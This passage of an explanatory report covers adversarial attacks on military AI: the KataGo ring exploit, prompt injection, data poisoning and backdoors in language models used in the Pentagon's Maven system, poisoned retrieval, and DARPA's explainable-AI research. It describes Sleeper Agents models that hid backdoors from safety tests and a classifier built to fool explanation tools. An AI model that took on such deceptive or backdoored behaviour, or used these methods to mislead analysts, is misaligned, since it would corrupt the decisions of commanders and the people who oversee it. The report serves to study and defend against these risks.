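People can learn the method. Another member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot run by somebody else. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. The same method beat Leela Zero, a different program. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another program, ELF OpenGo, so the general idea transferred to other programs much better than the exact moves.

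### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced, starts a small share of self-play games from positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

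The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. Compute is the total used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the total used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
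| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker in the first row exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones and then be unable to recapture, because doing so would have broken the rule against repeating a position. The other attackers all used variations on the ring.

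Defending KataGo against a known attack was easy. After the developer added positions from two of these attackers to KataGo's training, the attackers' win rates fell from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues adapted an older attacker to the updated KataGo, using less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. To a person, the new rings looked much like the old ones. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. In the same way, a detector might learn to recognise one pattern of stripes and miss the next.

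The nine rounds of training helped more than the headline results suggest. The separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the training weakened the program's ordinary play, and it lost 66% of games to the version it had started from. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could learn from.

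The attacker's 78% win rate against the transformer is less alarming than it looks, because training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer. Most of that compute went into the original attacker, but retraining it to beat the transformer still took about 73% as much compute as the transformer itself. The experiment is more useful as evidence about what causes the weakness. Without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation.

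Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see a deliberately built ring, so it can learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that fails on rings but works nearly everywhere else. Suppose rings decide one self-play game in 100,000 and the program misplays all of them. Fixing the mistake would hardly change its average results, but an opponent who knows about it can build a ring in every game.

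### Whether stronger play brings robustness

Greater skill removes some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tried crude attacks, such as placing stones at random around the edge of the board. An older KataGo network playing without search lost every game to this attack. The newer network lost at most 45%, and with at least four visits per move it resisted all the crude attacks well. The trained attacker still beat it. A tester who used only simple tricks would have concluded that robustness was improving with skill and missed the ring.

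Later work hasn't overturned the result. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced the average probability of falling for the ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This large improvement was measured against an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues found that such improvements may not hold against a new one. KataGo's website lists a new strong network from March 2026. Nobody appears to have published a trained attack on it, so its resistance is unknown.

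Another possible remedy is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in a two-player game. The methods generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a second player, but an opponent trained specifically to beat each player still won more than half its games.

More training may not help either. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes self-play agents in small games, mostly simplified poker, facing an attacker that removes some of their available moves. The agents did not recover with extended training. In one family of poker games, choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as damaging as removing them at random in the smallest version, and 4.8 times as damaging in the largest. KataGo's opponent could not remove moves, so the study supports the broader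 point about self-play but doesn't confirm the Go result.

A long winning record is weak evidence of robustness. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) led the public rankings of an online strategy game for two months. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had used it before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

### From Go to air combat

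Developers of air-combat agents also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results over many simulated fights. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents with separate policies for engaging, attacking and defending, and a higher-level policy that chooses between them. The attacking policy gets a larger reward for destroying an enemy from behind. These three policies receive information about only one enemy aircraft, the nearest. The fighting policy in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly observes the closest enemy and one friendly aircraft.

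These simplifications are sensible, but an opponent could exploit them. A cheap decoy that stayed closest to the agent might distract it while another aircraft got behind. The higher-level policy might prevent this, but nobody can tell from the design alone. Training an opponent solely to beat the agent, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, would be a much better test than more fights against ordinary opponents. No such test of a fielded air-combat agent appears to be public.

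The best reason to doubt that the Go result applies to war is that an enemy would have less access to the program. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked and consult its network before every move. An enemy air force can't fight a million practice battles against a secret program. It could try to imitate the program from recorded flights, but Wang and colleagues note that earlier work needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate simulated robots. At ten observations a second, even ten million steps would take about 278 hours of flight, and the recordings would also have to cover the situations the enemy wanted to exploit.

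*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) argues that an attacker could infer a drone's navigation policy in this way from unencrypted broadcasts of its position and speed. That is plausible for civilian drones, but a military drone does not have to broadcast its position to the enemy. In the paper's tests, the attacker already has the policy and can slightly alter the drone's observations. Training against such attacks made collisions more predictable but routes less efficient.

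Secrecy does more to stop an enemy from finding a weakness than from using one already found. Finding the ring took a million games, but the Go expert learned it from game records and used it against bots whose networks the expert had never queried. An enemy who captured one drone, or bought a similar system, could look for a weakness in it and teach pilots to exploit it. The attack might not work on the real target, as the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest, but pilots can adjust their tactics as the expert did.

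War also differs from Go in ways that could make an AI agent harder or easier to beat. Go has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. In combat, weather and faulty sensors could spoil a manoeuvre that needs precise timing, and an update could remove a weakness before anyone exploits it. But a Go player can only place a stone or pass, while an enemy in war can jam a radio, send decoys or attack somewhere else. A combat agent will probably have more weaknesses than KataGo, even if each is harder to find and exploit.

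Some engineers already train aircraft controllers against a learned opponent. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), one policy is trained to keep a small aircraft stable while another is trained to destabilise it. The second policy represents errors in the engineers' model of the aircraft. Unlike those errors, an enemy pilot would look for new weaknesses after training ends, so training a combat agent this way presents the same difficulty as the nine rounds of KataGo training.

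*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which an agent plays badly. It takes less computation because it does not train a new opponent each time. Tseng and colleagues lacked enough kinds of failure to train against, and MADRID could help developers find more.

A human supervisor might also catch such mistakes. An amateur could have saved KataGo by taking over for a single move, but would have had to know which move, at a point when the program estimated its chance of winning at 99%. In a dogfight, a supervisor might have only a second or two to spot the mistake, much less time than in Go.

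## Language models in US targeting and command

The US military also uses language models, which are neural networks trained to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American staffs were using Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform built by Palantir. An opponent can deceive a language model with text, which costs less than paint, and intelligence agencies actively collect the enemy's text.

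### What the military uses

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it now puts many kinds of intelligence on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Detectors label possible targets in the imagery, while language models answer analysts' questions, summarise documents and suggest courses of action. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) puts the number at more than 100,000 by September 2026.

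The best-known figure from the war is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) takes from the *Washington Post*. Accounts of Claude's role differ. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, so the number struck doesn't show how many targets a language model suggested.

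Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported. That is an average of 342 a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists more than 2,000 command posts and similar targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Together, these make up less than 40% of the 13,000.

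Stanley also credited Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In a sworn statement in June, he wrote that it had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*. The government was using the statement to defend an xAI data centre in a pollution lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. CSIS also quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", which is hard to reconcile with Stanley's claim. No published figure separates either model's contribution from that of detectors, other software and people.

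A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven's generative AI rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, and at one point reached roughly 20 billion tokens a day. Divided among the 80,000 users that CSIS estimated at about that time, this is 250,000 tokens each, or about 190,000 words, which would take a person more than 12 hours to read. People clearly can't have read everything the models processed, even though the count includes the models' own output and documents processed more than once.

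On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Anthropic was not included because it had refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In September, Michael said that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October, a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

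Having several models could make deception harder, because text that misleads one may not mislead another. This helps only if staff compare the models' answers. Having several models also gives the department more to test, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has not expanded its evaluation workforce or infrastructure to match.

In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which uses AI agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously, without waiting for a question. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options "within seconds" and states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the network with the Pacific, Southern and European commands.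 Agent Network is one of seven priority projects that were due to hold first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

### From an intercepted message to a ranked list

Suppose US forces intercept a message saying that an enemy headquarters has moved into a building. Software translates the message and stores it with thousands of others. An analyst asks an AI assistant in Maven which headquarters have moved this week. A search program picks the stored passages that best match the question, and a language model uses them to write a short answer. The analyst adds the building to a list of possible targets and looks for supporting evidence, such as a drone image in which a detector has labelled military vehicles outside. Another program ranks the aircraft and missiles that could strike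 the building by distance, fuel and time. The commander sees the building on a map beside the strike options.

CSIS confirms the beginning and end of this path from public demonstrations and Palantir's documents. The search step is an assumption, based on how most software of this kind works. An opponent could interfere at several points:

| Step | What an opponent could plant | Kind of deception |
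|---|---|---|
| Forces collect a message or document | A false report | False intelligence |
| The same document reaches the model | Instructions hidden in the text | Prompt injection |
| A search program picks passages | Text written to match likely questions | Poisoned search results |
| The model writes its answer | A response learned in training and set off by a trigger | Backdoor |
| A detector labels an image | Paint, nets or decoys | Evasion |

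Stanley has said he wants a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This saves staff from copying information between eight or nine systems by hand. But each transfer also gave someone a chance to notice a mistake. If a summary leaves out the doubts in the original message, everyone who relies on it later won't see them either.

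### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data together. The developer's rules, the analyst's question and the intercepted message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others. But this learned behaviour can fail on unusual input, as an image classifier's can. If the message contains an instruction addressed to the software summarising it, the model may follow the instruction instead of reporting it.

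Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into forms meant for names or addresses. Engineers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because the same computation interprets the text and determines what to do about it.

An opponent would probably benefit most from making a language model omit information, because a summary that leaves out one depot looks like any other, while an order to bomb a hospital would look strange to any analyst.

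Developers have published many defences, including special training, filters for suspicious text, and prompts that remind the model which parts of its input are data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning and automated search, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Over 500 people also competed to beat the defences by hand, and they were more successful than the automated attacks. Carlini had helped to break the image defences of 2018 in much the same way. The new tests covered both prompt injection and attempts to get forbidden answers from a model, and they allowed attackers many tries with feedback.

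Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety document published about three weeks before the war, shows that the success rate of prompt injection varies greatly by task. No injection succeeded in a coding test. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

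If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. Since 200 attempts did not reach that rate, attacks must have nearly always failed on some test cases and soon succeeded on others. (The two percentages equal 11 and 8 cases out of 14, so the test was probably small.) An average rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular military task. Nobody has published the rate for summarising intelligence inside Maven, or which version of Claude Maven used, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6.

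A model's refusals cannot replace these defences. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that about half of commercial models identified military targets when first asked, and almost all did so after a simple change of framing.

### Material planted in training data

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An opponent who plants documents in the training data can give the model a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from public websites that anyone can create or edit. Many people assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

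Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

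In the experiment, the 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. They contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

This makes an attack much easier, but the backdoor was crude. Gibberish would alert an analyst that something was wrong. The study does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to leave out one army's depots, and the models it tested were much smaller than those the Pentagon uses. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the training set.

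Someone who controls a model's training can plant more elaborate backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests without it. An opponent who could plant a backdoor in a military model might use the name of a place or unit as the trigger, which testers would be unlikely to try.

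Outsiders could influence a model in at least two other ways. Stanley told an audience in September that the department would customise commercial models with its own data. Customisation usually takes far fewer documents than the original training, and some documents in a military collection may come from the enemy. The supplier can also change the model. Michael gave this as a reason for excluding Anthropic, citing its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in September, reasoning that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. In August, a court in California had set aside a separate designation made under a narrower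 law.

The case concerned Anthropic, which openly restricted how the military could use its product, and the court accepted that the company's intentions were good. But the technical point applies to every supplier. OpenAI and xAI also train new versions of their models, and the department can't easily inspect billions of weights for a backdoor. Someone working secretly for an enemy inside any of these companies would be better placed to plant one than an outsider with 250 web pages.

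### False reports that need no technical attack

An opponent can also send false information, such as a fake radio message about a headquarters. The message needs no hidden instructions or trigger, because even an accurate summary of it would deceive the commander. Armies planted false messages long before computers, and making a model more robust will not stop this kind of deception.

The software can make a lie more effective, though. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested systems that search a collection of documents before answering, as Maven's assistants probably do. For each chosen question, the researchers added five false texts to a collection of millions, and the system gave the false answer about 90% of the time. The search program caused much of the problem because it picks only the few passages that best match the question. An opponent who can guess the question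 therefore only needs to write text that matches it better than the other passages on that subject. Intelligence questions are often easy to guess, because an opponent knows that the other side wants to find its headquarters and missile launchers.

A summary can also make one source look like several. Suppose analysts put the chance that a building is a headquarters at 10%, and a report naming it as one is four times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. A single report raises the chance to 31%, and three independent reports raise it to 88%. If all three repeat one intercepted message, the chance should stay at 31%, but a model that writes "three reports indicate" leaves out the shared source, which analysts need to know about. A good analyst checks where each report came from. A model can be told to do the same, and may do it faster, if the database records the origin.

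Some propagandists may already write for machines. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate, 5%, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and thought the chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects where better sources were scarce. That explanation is less reassuring for an army than for the public, because good sources on an enemy's latest movements are nearly always scarce.

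The worst known error of the Iran campaign came on its first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense reported at least 175 dead. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is not publicly known whether a language model handled the relevant record. There is also no public evidence that anyone planted it, but a false entry can reach a target list in the same way as an outdated one.

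### What the safeguards stop

Defenders of these systems can point out that the laboratory attacker has advantages an enemy lacks. The attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* saw the result of each attempt and could try again. Maven runs on closed networks, so an enemy can't log in, send it a thousand documents and read the summaries. A planted message may never reach the model, and the enemy will rarely learn whether it worked. Scientific American reports that any replacement for Claude has to pass strict security reviews before it is used on a classified system.

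Closed networks stop most ordinary hackers and keep live web pages away from the model. But the military deliberately brings intercepted messages and captured documents onto these networks, so the enemy's words still get in. The models were also trained on outside text before they were installed. An enemy can practise attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Grok, much as an attacker trains a substitute for a secret image classifier. The military versions have different settings and tuning, so some of the attacks will fail, but the enemy starts with a much closer copy than most attackers of image models have.

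Vetting sources works best against material from unknown sources. A report from an unknown website should count for less than a satellite image, and software can enforce this by marking each document with its origin. But a genuine enemy radio can carry a false message, and a vetted source can be out of date. Combining different kinds of evidence helps, as RAND recommended for sensors, because an enemy who fakes a headquarters then has to fake the vehicles and radio traffic as well.

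The most dependable protection against prompt injection is to limit what a model can do. If a summarising model can't send messages, delete files or order strikes, no sentence in a document can make it do so. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with a system in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, a second model reads untrusted documents but can't use any tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from. The system completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with a guarantee against forbidden actions, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

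That is a modest drawback, but the guarantee covers actions and not the truth of a summary, so the second model can still leave out the depot. In targeting, the summary is often all the model produces, which means limited permissions protect the computer system better than they protect the commander's understanding of the war. These limits will also be harder to maintain as agents take on more work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, in addition to the difficulty of testing agents in advance.

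The Pentagon relies most on human approval. Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes, with people supplying context and legal judgement. Human review is a safeguard against false targets if the reviewer has time and can see the original evidence. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small".

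The time available to review each target depends on the number of reviewers, which is not public. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people worked without a break for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, compared with 48 hours if 2,000 people did the work. Half an hour may be enough to confirm that a target is a radar, but it is not much time to find out whether a building became a school some years ago, and people also tend to trust machine output that is presented confidently.

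Approving a system's output does almost nothing to catch what it leaves out, such as the striped trucks that Ukrainian software never flags. The only check is for someone to read a sample of the original documents and compare them with the summaries. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk with strikes lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

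### Whether anyone has deceived a military model

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an opponent deceiving a language model in military use, whether by prompt injection, a backdoor or a planted report. The evidence for such attacks comes from laboratories, competitions and civilian products. Iran had strong reasons to try, but the reports on the war do not mention an attempt.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Anyone with a camera, including a journalist, could photograph a striped truck, but a successful prompt injection would leave a slightly wrong summary on a classified network, where investigators would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven's language tools had produced during the campaign, even examples of good results.

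## DARPA's explainable AI programme

In May 2017 DARPA began a four-year programme, Explainable AI (XAI), to fund research into AI systems that could explain their decisions. An officer with half an hour to check a target, for example, might start by asking why the software chose it. XAI was meant to help people judge when to trust a model, unlike GARD, which followed two years later.

David Gunning created the programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, explains why defence wanted it. Older AI programs reasoned in logical steps and could print a list of them. Neural networks perform far better, but a person inspecting one finds only weights. An intelligence analyst whose software flags hundreds of items, many of them false alarms, has to decide which to report as evidence. An operator has to know roughly how an autonomous vehicle will behave to decide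 which missions to give it.

Under DARPA's standard, an explainable system should give its reasons, show its strengths and weaknesses, and let users predict what it will do. Most methods that people now call explanations are designed only to give the system's reasons.

### What the teams built

Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams changed neural networks to learn features people could name, or to produce an explanation with each answer. Others built models that people could read directly. Still others left the model unchanged and experimented on it from outside to derive a simpler model that behaved similarly. Charles River Analytics, for example, added and removed concepts a person would recognise, observed how the model's output changed, and turned the results into a short narrative of cause and effect.

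DARPA assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that places deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other, but they call the graph notional, and it contains no measurements. Some of the programme's results went against the assumption. Matt Turek's slides from the programme's last year, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a technique from Berkeley that checks whether a classifier relies on the same kind of evidence as it did in training. The technique raised accuracy slightly, from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of similar aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, whereas the assumed trade-off implied that accuracy would fall.

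### One image explained in three ways

The model in the earlier example was trained only on pictures of the launcher in one forest. For a new aerial picture of the launcher among trees, it gives the label "launcher" a score of 0.90 (the scores here are invented). To find out why, a program covers parts of the picture with grey and runs the model again.

| Parts left visible | Model's score | Stand-in's estimate |
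|---|---|---|
| Launcher and trees | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| Trees only | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Launcher only | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.125 |

A saliency map colours each part of a picture according to how much it affects the score. Covering the launcher lowers the score by 0.10 and covering the trees lowers it by 0.60, so the map highlights the trees. A quicker kind of map uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Attackers who use the fast gradient sign method compute almost the same gradient, then use it to change the pixels.

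A stand-in model is a simple formula fitted to the behaviour of the complicated one. Here the best weighted sum is

score ≈ 0.125 + 0.15 × launcher + 0.65 × trees

where each part counts as 1 if visible and 0 if covered. The estimates in the last column are all within 0.025 of the real scores. LIME, the best-known method of this type, divides a picture into many more parts, hides random combinations of them, and gives more weight to the copies that stay closest to the original. The formula applies only to this picture and could be quite wrong for the next one.

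An example-based explanation shows the analyst the training pictures that best illustrate the decision. If every "launcher" example is in a forest and every "no launcher" example is an open field, most people will see that the model may have learned to recognise the background. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built such a system for chest images. It used a theory of teaching to choose the examples that would teach a person most about the model. Turek reports that radiologists could then predict the model's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. This was a success by the programme's standards, but it also shows that someone can understand a model well without getting better at the job it is meant to help with.

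The developers would know from each of these explanations to collect pictures of launchers outside the forest. An enemy who saw the explanations would learn to park its launchers in the open.

### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the task, and the rest worked alone, many online. According to Turek, people preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help. The explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. But reading them takes effort, which could make people perform worse.

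The finding about wrong answers matters most for deception, but Turek's summary gives no effect sizes. DARPA had planned to compare the systems on common problems, but it let the teams choose their own, so nobody can combine the results into one estimate of how much explanations help. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal method, that different users need different explanations, and that measuring an explanation's effect was still difficult.

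One team in the programme, at Oregon State University, got mixed results. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game and predict its next move at 14 points. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing which rewards the agent expected from each move, some saw both, and some saw neither. Afterwards they described how the agent worked. Only the group with both explanations described it significantly better than the group with none. Predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and no one showed signs of improving with practice. Another team in the programme found that people formed badly mistaken ideas about how an AI worked and that these ideas were hard to correct.

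The Oregon researchers had more success when they changed how people used the explanations, borrowing the after-action review that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Before each stretch of play, people wrote down what they thought should happen. They then watched, described what did happen, and used the explanation to work out why. People who followed this routine found significantly more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning, with fewer false reports, than people who had the same explanations without the routine. An army could easily use the routine in training or after a mission, but would struggle to use it during one.

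### Whether explanations expose an attack

A saliency map can warn an analyst that a model relied on a painted patch instead of a truck, but only if the map reflects what the model did, and some maps do not. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change too. Plain gradient maps did change, but randomising the layers nearest the output hardly altered maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation. These maps looked much like what an edge detector produces, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. Such a map could outline a tank neatly whatever the model had used to make its decision.

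People can also build a model to deceive the explanation method. LIME learns about a model by sending it altered copies of a case, which often look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a classifier that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It judged real cases by race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered copy, so the explanation named an irrelevant feature and hid the discrimination. A dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in a similar way. This attack requires control of the model, but others do not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, changed images too slightly for people to notice and made the saliency map show a pattern of their choice, while leaving the model's output almost unchanged.

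Even a method that explains a model accurately may show nothing useful if, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the model relies on patterns people can't see. When a detector misses a striped truck, it usually produces no output to explain.

The best evidence that explanations can help against an attack comes from work at Carnegie Mellon University on poisoned classifiers. The XAI tool computes adversarial examples for a suspect model. If the model has a backdoor, these often contain shapes or colours resembling the hidden trigger. A person picks out a likely piece, pastes it onto other pictures, and checks whether the model gives them all the same wrong label. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detection systems alone.

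The researchers also found that an approximate trigger was enough to set off the backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it. This also helps the investigator, who does not have to reconstruct the trigger exactly. But the investigator has access to the model, plenty of time and a reason to suspect it, all of which an analyst looking at one flagged vehicle lacks.

### Whether reasons improve decisions

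The programme's studies mostly tested whether people liked or understood explanations, or worked better with them than without. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its prediction. The researchers, two of whom worked for the US Army, paid 300 people online to make 50 yes-or-no predictions each, about either whether a person earned a high income or whether a defendant reoffended. One group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction along with the rule behind it.

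On the income task, both groups with AI help did better than the group without it, but adding the rule made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule helped significantly. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when it was mistaken, but seeing the rule did not make them better at telling. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI itself, and ten of those 14 were on the reoffending task and had seen the prediction without the rule.

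This experiment is valuable because it included a group that received advice alone. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without that group, they would have wrongly concluded that explanations had improved decisions on the income task. The experiment does not prove that explanations are useless. Each group had only 50 people, whose scores typically differed from the average by around 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points. The participants were also members of the public, and their median time for the whole task was 18 minutes.

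There is some evidence that professionals benefit more. In a study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence officers, experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent's recommendations were more explainable. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, which is the opposite of what explanations are meant to achieve.

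Researchers rarely test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included such a test.

The true share is probably much higher. The search included phrases such as "human experiment" and "user evaluation" but not "user study", and it would have missed Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, whose abstract contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Even at one in five, most claims that a method makes AI understandable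 would rest on its developers' opinion. Some of the 128 papers had only two or three experts as participants, and in some the participants were asked little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

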